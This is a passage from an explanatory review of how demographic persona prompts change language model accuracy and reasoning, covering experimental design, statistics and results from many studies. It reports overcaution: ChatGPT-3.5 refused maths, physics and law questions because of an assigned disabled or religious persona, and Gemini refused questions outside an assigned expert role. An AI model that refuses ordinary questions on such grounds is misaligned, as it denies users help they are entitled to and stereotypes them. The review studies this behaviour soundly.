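# How demographic personas change language model reasoning, and whether the cause is social bias in training data

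## What a demographic probe is and how its effect is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently when the prompt names a social group, even when the group has no bearing on the answer. In *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT-3.5 solved a mathematics problem when told to answer as an able-bodied person. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, it said it could not answer, citing the disability. Yet when the researchers asked it directly which group is better at mathematics, it said that disability makes no difference.

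### Models and prompts

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a reply, software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often.

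Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, developers use example conversations and human judgments of the model's replies to adjust it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason at length. The model could pick up a generalisation about a social group at either stage.

A system prompt holds instructions for the whole conversation, and a user prompt holds the question. Gupta and colleagues put the identity in the system prompt and the mathematics problem in the user prompt. Many models then write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, treat this text as another output rather than a record of how the model reached its answer, because something in the prompt can change a decision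 without appearing in the reasoning as a reason for it.

A demographic term is a word or phrase that names a social group, such as one defined by race, gender, religion, disability, age or political affiliation. A person's name or way of writing can signal group membership less directly. A demographic probe deliberately inserts or swaps such a term or signal and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

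### Where the term stands

The same phrase can describe the model, the user or somebody else, and a change in the output means something different in each position.

An assigned persona is an identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt. One of Gupta and colleagues' instructions includes the sentence "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." A model that answers incorrectly under that instruction may be following it by writing what it predicts such a person would write. If so, the drop in accuracy is evidence about the abilities the model associates with the group, but much weaker evidence about how the model would treat a member of the group who asked for help.

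When the demographic term describes the user, the prompt gives the model a fact about its reader but doesn't tell it to imitate anyone. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) includes demographic details in the context of programming requests in this way. This also happens outside experiments. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) points to the personalised responses that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in April 2025, which can draw on earlier information such as the user's gender. A user may welcome a change in tone or examples, but gets poorer service if the program is worse or the answer is wrong.

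The term can also describe a person the model is judging, such as a patient, a job applicant or a borrower. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swaps a patient's gender and first name but keeps all the clinical content. A shift here means the model treated similar cases differently. But the attribute is sometimes relevant to the decision, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, left out questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer when they swapped patients' genders.

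These differences are one reason to distinguish two senses of "bias". Arcuschin and colleagues use the word descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute in the input. In the normative sense, the shift is also unfair. Measurement alone can't establish unfairness, because it depends on the task and how the attribute relates to it.

Differences in a model's answers across personas are harder to justify when the question has a correct answer, because the solution to an equation, for example, is the same whoever solves it. Sorokovikova and colleagues compared the opening salary offers that a Claude model suggested for male and female personas in a senior medical post. There is no correct salary in that case, so a defender of the model could argue that its suggestions mirror real pay. Opinion questions have the same problem, because real groups differ in their opinions.

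The attribute must also be irrelevant to the ability under test. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used only tasks with verifiable answers, but still treated some attributes as relevant. They expect a persona with a primary-school education to score below one with a graduate degree, and count that ordering as a success. A name or a favourite colour should not affect the score. Race, gender, religion and disability are likewise irrelevant to questions of algebra or chemistry, and Gupta and colleagues see "no justifiable reason" for any of their 19 personas to score lower.

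### Pairs and baselines

Most of the evidence comes from a paired design, which *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) defines formally. Let C be everything in the prompt that is not demographic, let T be a template that joins C to a demographic expression, and let a and a′ be two values of the attribute, say "Jewish" and "Christian". The experimenter builds two prompts, T(C, a) and T(C, a′), that differ only in the demographic expression, and compares what the model does with each.

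It is hard to change one demographic attribute without changing something else. Turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into a man with a new first name changes both gender and name. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore adds a gender-only swap, which keeps "Keisha", and a name-only swap from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", both Black female names. If the name-only swap changes the triage decision, neither gender nor race is an obvious explanation. Differences in text length can also distort the comparison. In *Instability Floors*, a study of clinical decision agents, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) matched the word counts of their patient descriptors after an earlier design had confounded limited English proficiency with the surface form of the text. They also caution that swapping a string tests whether the model's output depends on that string, but does not show what would have happened if the patient had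 belonged to another group.

Researchers can compare two personas with each other, but to tell which one changed the model's answers they need a baseline. The obvious baseline is a prompt with no persona. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) creates one by deleting a single profile line and keeping everything else the same. Other studies match their prompts only roughly. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), the persona-free answers covered 1,000 headlines per condition while the persona answers covered 300, and the persona prompts lacked one of the instructions, so only the comparisons among personas are free of these differences. Even without an assigned persona, chatbots have a default Assistant persona, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links to a particular direction in the model's internal activity.

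A second baseline uses the persona instruction with "a human" as the persona. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between this baseline and using no persona in ChatGPT-3.5. The man, woman and Caucasian personas did not score significantly below "a human", but most other personas did. This hints that "a human" implied some default demographics.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, alongside the neutral role "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. The spread in scores among the 30 neutral prompts shows how much wording alone can change results, and the personas' scores spread more widely in every model. Part of the extra spread comes from having more personas than neutral prompts, since the best and worst of 162 prompts will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of 30 even if all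 the differences are noise. This cannot plausibly account for the largest gap reported, 38.56 percentage points between two GPT-3.5 personas on a test of common misconceptions, but it could easily account for small ones. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports a best persona at 76.7% against a baseline of 75.2% for one newer model on commonsense questions, and a persona chosen for having the highest score will tend to look a little better than it is.

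### Sensitivity to wording and to chance

Many kinds of prompt edits can change a model's accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers in an unexpected form, and they find recent models less sensitive than the older figures imply. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues still saw accuracy fall by almost 30 points after adding irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours.

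A demographic swap also changes the prompt's wording, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with demography. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like a large gender effect.

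A probe's effect can be measured by comparing it with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The shares need to match because paraphrasing more of the text can change more answers. On one triage question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase altered more of the text. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study using this method, 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for a more colourful writing style and none for gender. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed a modest gender effect. With enough data, the method can detect small effects. On 4,472 biographies, changing the text to describe a woman lowered a Qwen model's odds of "professor" over "nurse" by roughly two-fifths, although it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

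A model's answers can also change by chance, even when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran identical prompts ten times and found that their main clinical agent gave different answers in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated these differences in three of the four models they ran locally, but the answers of a model on a remote service still varied.

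Subtracting this floor from the flip rate can hide a real effect. Suppose a model approves a case 50% of the time under one descriptor and 60% of the time under another. With one draw from each, the two decisions differ with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 50%. Two draws under the first descriptor also differ 50% of the time. The subtraction gives zero even though the approval rate rose by ten percentage points, because the flip rate counts changes toward approval and changes toward denial alike.

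### Reading the numbers

Studies report falls in accuracy either in percentage points or relative to the baseline score. A model that scores 60% under a baseline and 39% under a persona has lost 21 percentage points, which is a relative drop of 35% (21/60). From a baseline of 20%, the same relative drop would be only seven points. Relative figures also depend on which persona is the starting point, since going from 39% to 60% is a rise of 54%. Gupta and colleagues report relative drops, so their percentages are larger than the corresponding point differences.

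For yes-or-no decisions, the counts in a paired table carry more information than any single rate. Take 1,000 invented loan applications, each decided twice with only the applicant's group changed:

| | Approved as group B | Rejected as group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as group A | 600 | 50 |
| Rejected as group A | 20 | 330 |

The model changed its decision on 70 applications, or 7%. It approved 650 as group A and 620 as group B, a net difference of three percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 50 to 20 could easily arise if flips in both directions were equally likely. It ignores the 930 applications where nothing changed:

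(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 ≈ 12.9

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and 12.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. If the flips had split 35 to 35, the model would still have changed 7% of its decisions, but the statistic would be zero. A zero would not rule out a demographic effect, because opposite effects on different kinds of applicant can cancel.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this test to loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. They changed one sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 applications, and the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. Because they screened many attributes, they tightened the significance threshold in proportion to the number of attributes.

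### Shift, stereotype and source

A significant test supports the claim that the answers shift. Two further claims often travel with it, and each needs evidence of its own.

One possibility is that the shift matches a stereotype, a widely shared generalisation about the group. The favourite-colour result suggests that shifts can also occur without one, since no familiar stereotype links liking green to being bad at mathematics. The loan result favours religious minorities, which is not what simple prejudice would predict. *Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions that flips do not by themselves measure stereotyping, and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness. Better evidence of stereotyping would be a drop in performance only in the subjects where the stereotype predicts one, or a refusal that cites the group as its reason, like ChatGPT-3.5's reply about disability.

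The other claim is that the model learned the stereotype from its training text. This is plausible for gender and occupation. Yang and colleagues note that the association between them is well documented in training corpora. But a resemblance between the corpus and the output does not show how the output came about. Gupta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their model's refusals come from pretraining, from later training on human preferences or from hard-coded rules applied to its output. Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, can show which parts of the network produce a difference, but tracing that difference to its source requires evidence about the training data or comparisons between stages of training.

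## Accuracy tests with assigned personas

Most later work on personas and accuracy starts from an experiment that Gupta and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had ChatGPT-3.5 answer about 4,200 questions under each of 19 personas, which covered disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation. The questions came from 24 datasets, 22 of which belong to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. The other two cover sports reasoning and short Python programs.

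The researchers drafted ten persona instructions and kept three. An instruction qualified only if the model, told to be an 18-year-old with a specified disability, religion, race, hair colour and sexual orientation, answered seven questions about itself correctly. Because this screening favours instructions that the model follows closely, the results describe how it behaves when firmly instructed to adopt a persona, not when a prompt mentions somebody's identity in passing.

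Each reported accuracy is the average of nine runs at temperature zero, three for each of three instructions. The physically disabled persona's average drop was 40% across all three instructions, but 53% under the worst one. These differences matter because a real product would normally use only one instruction.

### Size of the drops

The physically disabled and religious personas were each more than 35% less accurate than the baseline persona, "a human". The disabled persona even scored below "an average human". These two and the atheist persona did significantly worse than the baseline on at least 20 of the 24 datasets, while the African persona did so on only four.

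Gupta and colleagues also report that 80% of the personas showed bias in ChatGPT-3.5. They counted a persona if it caused a significant drop on at least one dataset. If the 24 tests were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, a persona with no real effect would still meet this criterion about 46% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁴). The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of a real effect for personas with drops on only a few datasets. But chance can't explain significant drops on 20 datasets, so the evidence for a real effect comes from the personas with drops on many datasets.

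The drops also varied widely by subject. The religious persona's accuracy fell 69% on college chemistry but only 11% on high school world history, a drop too small to be significant. For the disabled persona, world history was among the worst subjects, with a drop of 64%.

The other three models were tested with only 12 personas, one instruction and a single run. GPT-4-Turbo did best. Five of its 12 personas (42%) differed significantly from "a human" in overall accuracy: the disabled, religious and atheist personas and the supporters of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The 80% for ChatGPT-3.5 isn't directly comparable, because it counts drops on any single dataset. The gaps were also much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, although the Trump supporter still scored 15% below the Obama supporter on some datasets.

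Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored significantly below the baseline under 10 of the 12 personas. Its pattern differed from ChatGPT-3.5's, with a fairly small gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas but significant differences between two of the gender personas on 13 datasets. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the June version used in the main experiment, with significant drops for all 12 personas.

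### Refusals and wrong answers

With assigned personas, ChatGPT-3.5 lost accuracy because it sometimes declined to answer, citing the persona, and sometimes answered incorrectly. As a religious person, it declined by citing beliefs centred on faith and morality and a lack of expertise in physics. As a Trump supporter, it declined a chemistry question by citing its focus on the President's policies.

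Abstentions made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors, 49% of the religious persona's and 35% of the atheist persona's. The share was under 11% for the race, gender and political personas.

A rough calculation shows that refusals alone could account for the drop in accuracy. Suppose the baseline scores 60% and the disabled persona 39%, a relative drop of 35%. The persona then gets 61% of the questions wrong, and if 58% of those errors are abstentions, it refused about 35% of all the questions. It answered the other 65% and got 39% of the total right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 60%, the same as the baseline's. But if it refused the harder questions, its reasoning could still be worse than the baseline's on the ones it answered.

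Gupta and colleagues compared two personas only on questions that neither refused, so a difference in question difficulty can't produce the accuracy gap. The gap shrank for pairs with many refusals, such as able-bodied and disabled, but large differences remained on some datasets. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter still scored 39% below the Obama supporter.

This is good evidence that a persona can change the answers as well as the willingness to answer. But it's less precise than the main results, because the comparison used one instruction and one run, and the college mathematics set has only 99 questions. If the Obama supporter got 35 of them right, a 39% drop would be about 14 questions. The analysis also covered five pairs on 24 datasets, so a few large gaps could easily appear by chance.

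### Fit with stereotypes

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the drops follow prevalent stereotypes. Their evidence is strongest for religion. The religious persona scored far below the atheist one in college physics (56%) and high school chemistry (56%), but the two were level in mathematics and ethics. This pattern looks more like the familiar idea that faith and science conflict than a general belief that religious people are less able, which would predict a drop in every subject.

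The political results also tend to follow stereotypes. The Trump supporter persona scored 27% below the Obama supporter persona on moral scenarios and 49% below on Python programming. The gaps between the lifelong Democrat and lifelong Republican personas were smaller, and the largest was 17%, in law. For disability, the model states the stereotype outright in its refusals, for example by saying that as a physically disabled person it can't do legal analysis.

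Part of this agreement comes from how the researchers chose what to examine. They took the three groups with the largest effects, then picked five pairs of personas because they reflected known stereotypes. In a fairer test, researchers would first write down the stereotype's prediction for every persona and subject, then count how many were right and how many were wrong.

Several results don't fit common stereotypes. The "woman" persona had the highest overall score of all 19 personas, despite the widespread stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. (The overall score could hide a drop in mathematics, since only 198 of the 4,200 questions come from the two pure mathematics sets.) The race effects were smaller than a reader of the social psychology of race might expect, and the Asian persona lost almost 20% on some datasets. The atheist persona is the hardest to explain, because it scored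 significantly below "a human" on at least 20 datasets and no common stereotype holds that atheists are bad at most academic subjects. In one abstention under this persona, the stated reason for not answering a question about an absolute poverty line was disbelief in a divine authority that would draw one.

That reply suggests a different mechanism, in which the model tries to make its answer relevant to the assigned label and drifts away from the question. This would affect religious and atheist personas alike. It would also help explain why, in a test of 13 combined personas, a disabled religious person scored higher than either a disabled person or a religious person. If the effects of stereotypes simply added up, the combined persona should have scored lower than both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each half of the description offsets the other on questions where only one of them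 lowers accuracy. Stereotypes still seem necessary to explain the content of the refusals, but they aren't enough to predict the scores.

### Prompt remedies

The researchers then tried to remove the gap by adding a sentence to the persona instruction. They tested two pairs of personas, each on four datasets chosen because the gap was large. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy for the second persona in each pair, averaged over the pair's four datasets.

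| Addition to the instruction | Able-bodied to disabled | Atheist to religious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 48% | 51% |
| Longer version: refusing "is not acceptable" | 26% | 46% |
| Avoid stereotypes (two wordings) | 35%, 33% | 40%, 44% |
| Treat the role as equal to any human (two wordings) | 25%, 25% | 54%, 59% |
| Make every effort to answer, within the role | 39% | 83% |
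| Add "who is an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| Name a matching profession | 6% | 1% |

Gupta and colleagues describe the general instructions as having minimal to no effect. This slightly understates the result for disability, where asking the model to treat the role as equal to any human cut the average gap from 44% to 25%. But the same instruction did nothing for the religious persona, and individual results varied too much for the instructions to be a reliable remedy. One of the two warnings against stereotypes turned a 38% drop in college mathematics into a 9% gain, while the drop in world history stayed above 70%.

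The only fix that worked consistently was adding a profession relevant to the questions, which almost eliminated the accuracy gaps between personas. For history questions, the personas changed from "a physically disabled person" and "an able-bodied person" to a physically disabled historian and an able-bodied historian. For law questions, both personas were lawyers.

The persona instruction requires the model to imitate a particular person's abilities but gives only a group label, so the model has to fill in how much history that person knows. It apparently inferred this from the label, which had little effect once the prompt supplied that information. This suggests that the model could still do the task and was predicting that its character couldn't. The explanation doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because a person who judged strangers in this way would be stereotyping them.

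Naming a profession is a practical fix only if somebody knows the subject of the question in advance. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a poem that explains magnetism to a five-year-old, which needs several kinds of skill at once. The more general phrase "who is an expert in the subject" avoids this problem, but it left the disability gap at 50%.

### More personas and a neutral control

The 2023 experiment lacked a good measure of how much accuracy changes when a neutral role is reworded. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured this using 30 versions of "helpful assistant". They also used a plainer instruction, "You are a" followed by the persona, without asking the model to imitate anybody's knowledge.

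Personas still changed accuracy significantly in all seven models and on all three question sets, which were MMLU; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; and BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups. Averaged over the three sets, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.8 percentage points in GPT-3.5 and 4.6 points in GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored lowest as a "person with fascism ideology". A model that scores low on TruthfulQA while playing a fascist is arguably acting the part faithfully, so the widest gaps here are weak evidence about the effects of race, gender or disability.

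Some rankings held across models. The atheist persona scored higher than every religious persona on TruthfulQA, although it had been among the worst affected in the 2023 experiment. On MMLU, "man" and "woman" both scored higher than "nonbinary person" and "transgender person". When Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged overall MMLU scores across the models, the prompt with no persona ranked above all 162 personas. Some of the accuracy lost under a demographic persona may therefore come from having any persona at all.

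A persona can lower accuracy by making the model favor a group, as well as by making it think less of one. Each question in the BBQ test mentions two people, and in half the cases the text doesn't say enough to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". When one of the people belonged to the persona's own group, the model tended to pick that person. All 18 personas with a matching group in the test ranked lower on questions about their own group than they did overall. The pansexual persona fell from 4th place overall to 188th on those questions. Picking the person from the persona's group often went against the social stereotype, so it made the model look less biased on BBQ's own scale while making it less accurate.

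The refusals in this study are hard to explain by a stable view of each group, because the rate could change greatly with the term used. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused three times as often when assigned the persona "homosexual person" as when assigned "gay person". The paired terms aren't perfect synonyms, but a stereotype about the group should affect both. Caution about particular words, perhaps learned because they often appear in hostile text, would explain the difference better. Refusals still differed by race. "Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models, with an average refusal rate of 9.0%, compared with 4.3% for "white person".

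### Irrelevant details

If any added detail can lower accuracy, tests of demographic labels need a comparison with meaningless labels. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made that comparison in *Principled Personas*, using names and favourite colours as the meaningless labels. They tested nine open models, three sizes each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions.

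The robustness score is the worst result among a set of irrelevant personas minus the score with no persona. A model that ignores the irrelevant details should score zero. For sets of 12 names or six colours, the worst result was significantly below the no-persona score on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Taking the worst result exaggerates the drop, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average in a separate regression that doesn't select the worst case.

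Larger models weren't more robust. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest in the study, was at the 59% end of the range for favourite colours. No stereotype attaches to a favourite colour, so social bias alone does not easily explain why personas lower accuracy. The results for names are harder to interpret. The names include Muhammad, Fatima, Gustavo and Yumi, which may carry demographic information, and the robustness score doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of having any name.

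The same study tested three remedies. The first was an instruction that irrelevant attributes must not affect the quality of the answer, similar to the warning against stereotypes in the 2023 experiment. In the second, the model answered without a persona and then revised its answer in character. The third combined the two. These remedies made results worse in the smaller models. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they brought the robustness score closer to zero without hurting the performance of expert personas. Prompt remedies can therefore help some later models even though they failed in ChatGPT-3.5, but remedies that work for names and colours may not work for religion or disability.

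Revising a first answer also made personas that ought to differ, such as people with little and much schooling, more alike. This may be a drawback for a developer who wants the model to imitate a ten-year-old convincingly, but not for one who only wants correct answers.

### Roles that imply knowledge or ignorance

In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School technical report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas whose descriptions include their level of ability. They gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 harder MMLU-style questions, and repeated every question 25 times under each prompt. The personas were world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

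Telling a model it was an expert didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the science questions, no expert persona beat the plain prompt in any model. On the other set, five expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by up to about nine percentage points, but none significantly helped the other five models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which tested six models on MMLU, found that every version of its expert persona lowered accuracy.

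Personas that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. All three lowered the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on the science questions. In one exception, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by almost ten points, which Basil and colleagues treat as a quirk of the model.

The most useful finding for interpreting the 2023 experiment is that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when it had to play an expert in an unrelated field. It declined in an average of 10.6 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. Refusing a physics question as an economist closely resembles refusing it as a religious person, because in both cases the model treats the role as a limit on what it may know. Unlike being religious, though, being an economist is evidence about a person's training in physics. The refusal therefore comes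 from following the role, and the social bias lies in the assumption about which roles imply ignorance.

### A benchmark with demographic labels

*DIF* (Demographic Implicit Fairness; Yin and Huang, 2025) turned the basic design into a score for ranking models. The baseline prompt is "You are a helpful American assistant", with an instruction to embody that identity closely. Each test prompt adds one demographic label, as in "a helpful Asian American assistant". The model then answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions in grade-school mathematics.

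Let s₀ be the number of correct answers under the baseline and sᵢ the number under persona i, with N personas in all. The bias is the average relative difference, ignoring its direction:

Bias = (1/N) Σ |s₀ − sᵢ| / s₀

DIF = 100 × (1 − √Bias)

A model that scores the same with every persona as at baseline gets 100. The square root spreads out the top of the scale, where most models score, so the scores must be converted back to show the average difference from the baseline. Llama-3.2-3B's score of 66.8 corresponds to a difference of 11%, and Llama-3.3-70B's score of 91.6 to 0.7%. Because the formula ignores direction, a model also loses points when personas improve its accuracy, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B. Of its 21 personas, all but female, male, straight and able-bodied beat the baseline.

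Yin and Huang added a control that most persona studies lack. They replaced the demographic labels with random strings and measured the bias score again. Real labels produced significantly more variation than random strings in four of the eight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. For the other four, the test provided no good evidence that the label's meaning mattered.

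The individual results allow a sharper test of stereotyping than the overall score. These are the correct answers out of 1,000 for three of the four models that passed the random-string test:

| Persona | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 302 | 258 | 597 |
| White | 270 | 243 | 590 |
| Black | 264 | 224 | 598 |
| Asian | 210 | 224 | 592 |
| Jewish | 214 | 219 | 591 |
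| Female | 296 | 252 | 593 |
| Male | 300 | 267 | 599 |
| Able-bodied | 290 | 249 | 588 |
| Physically disabled | 165 | 218 | 597 |

With the disabled persona, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy falls 45% below the baseline, a steeper drop than in ChatGPT-3.5. The Asian and Jewish personas have the next largest drops, about 30% each. The test is arithmetic, which both groups are stereotyped as being good at, so a model that reproduced the stereotype would have scored near the top with these personas. Something other than a stereotype of poor mathematical ability makes these labels disrupt the small model.

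Scores this low may not reflect reasoning. If the questions have the usual four options, guessing would get about 250 right, so Llama-3.2-3B was barely above chance under the baseline. A score of 165 would then mean that the model often gave no usable answer. Yin and Huang found that more accurate models tended to have less bias, and they argue that the bias is a failure to ignore irrelevant information. That trend is suggestive at best, because they tested only eight models and some could hardly do the task.

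Llama-3.1-70B was tested in both this benchmark and the study of names and colours. Its benchmark scores stay between 590 and 606 under every label, but in the other study a favourite colour significantly lowered its accuracy on 59% of tasks. These results are compatible because the benchmark covers easy arithmetic, while the other study covers 27 tasks of many kinds and counts the worst of six colours. How sensitive a model appears to be to personas can therefore depend heavily on the questions used.

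### Newer models

On ordinary exam questions, large, recent models have mostly not shown the large accuracy drops seen in 2023. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared ten persona conditions with a plain prompt on a test of cultural knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed by 0.3 percentage points, and neither it nor Gemini 2.0 Flash differed significantly from the baseline under any persona. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B lost 8.5 points, but many of its responses were empty, so the cause is unclear. AfriqueQwen-14B lost five or six points under every persona, so the choice of persona made little difference.

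*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* reports similar results. The best personas scored slightly differently from the no-persona baseline, and for Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B, even the best persona sometimes scored about a point below it.

Results on tasks that take many steps look less settled. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) assigned 23 personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B acting as agents, taking a series of actions instead of giving one answer. In a competitive card game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no persona, 47.8 as an Asian person and 45.0 as a person from Africa. On operating-system and database tasks, the changes were usually within two to five points.

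The direction of these effects differed between models. With a white persona, DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game rose to 77.0, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 61.7 to 37.9, its lowest among the racial and geographic personas. A Christian persona lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by more than 20 points and slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's. If all three models had learned the same social stereotypes from broadly similar text, their persona rankings should agree more closely.

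The baseline also makes the drops hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues introduced each persona with a short exchange in which the user assigns the role and the assistant accepts it. The baseline omitted this exchange. GPT-4o-mini lost between 7 and 19 points in the card game under all six racial and geographic personas, so some of that loss may come from the added exchange. Comparisons between personas avoid this problem, but some rest on very few cases. The paper links the male persona's poor score on household tasks to stereotypes about men and housework. That score was 88% of the baseline's 52, or about 46. Every household score in the paper's table of racial personas is an even number, which is consistent with a set of 50 tasks. If so, the male persona failed about three more tasks than the baseline did.

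These studies don't show exactly how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better models, because they also changed the instructions and the questions. The instruction in the first experiment asked for the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and most later ones don't. Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave that same instruction to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 in *From Single to Societal*, but they were studying which agent concedes in a discussion. The clearest comparison is still the original one between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, where the stronger model showed smaller gaps under a similar instruction.

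As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published accuracy test that assigns demographic personas to a model released in 2026. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, from September, tests older models, and its personas describe the user instead of the model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small version of Qwen3.5, which was released in 2026, and finds that personas still shift its answers. But the questions concern opinions, decisions and social judgments, so a shift isn't an error.

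## Tests of how an assigned persona weighs evidence

Most questions in the accuracy tests were unrelated to the persona's identity. On other questions, such as whether a gun ban reduces crime, people with different identities often want different answers. On these, a persona might lower accuracy selectively, by making the model accept evidence that suits the assigned identity and reject evidence that doesn't. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning when people do it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, compare it to a lawyer building a case for a conclusion chosen in advance.

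### Motivated reasoning in people

A well-known test of motivated reasoning uses a small table of invented results. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave it to 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some participants read about a trial of a skin cream, and others about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the gun version with these numbers:

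| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare rates. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of the others (107 of 128), so these figures favour gun control. A common mistake is to compare only the counts, 223 and 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer but keeps the arithmetic the same, so researchers can compare how often people answer correctly when the result suits their politics and when it doesn't.

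In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of answers were wrong. On the gun tables, partisans with strong numerical skills were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for those with weak skills. Stagnaro and colleagues repeated the test on five political topics with 2,355 Americans and found a smaller average gap of 9.3 points, which didn't grow with numerical skill. The effect also depends on the topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tables about subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

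Kahan and colleagues explain the gap by what people have at stake. A mistaken belief about gun control does an individual almost no harm, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. A language model playing a Democrat has no friends or colleagues whose trust it could lose. If its answers show the same pattern, a likelier explanation is that it predicts what a Democrat would answer.

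### Evidence that suits the persona

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this pattern, using eight personas that covered four political and demographic attributes. One task was to tell true headlines from false ones. The other, which appears to be based on Kahan and colleagues' table, was to interpret numerical evidence.

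Political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate tables of evidence on gun control correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Read literally, this is a relative difference. For example, a persona that was right 40% of the time when the answer didn't suit its politics would be right 76% of the time when it did, or only 56% if the 90% referred to odds. "Up to" means this is the largest effect found, so the effect in a typical model may be much smaller.

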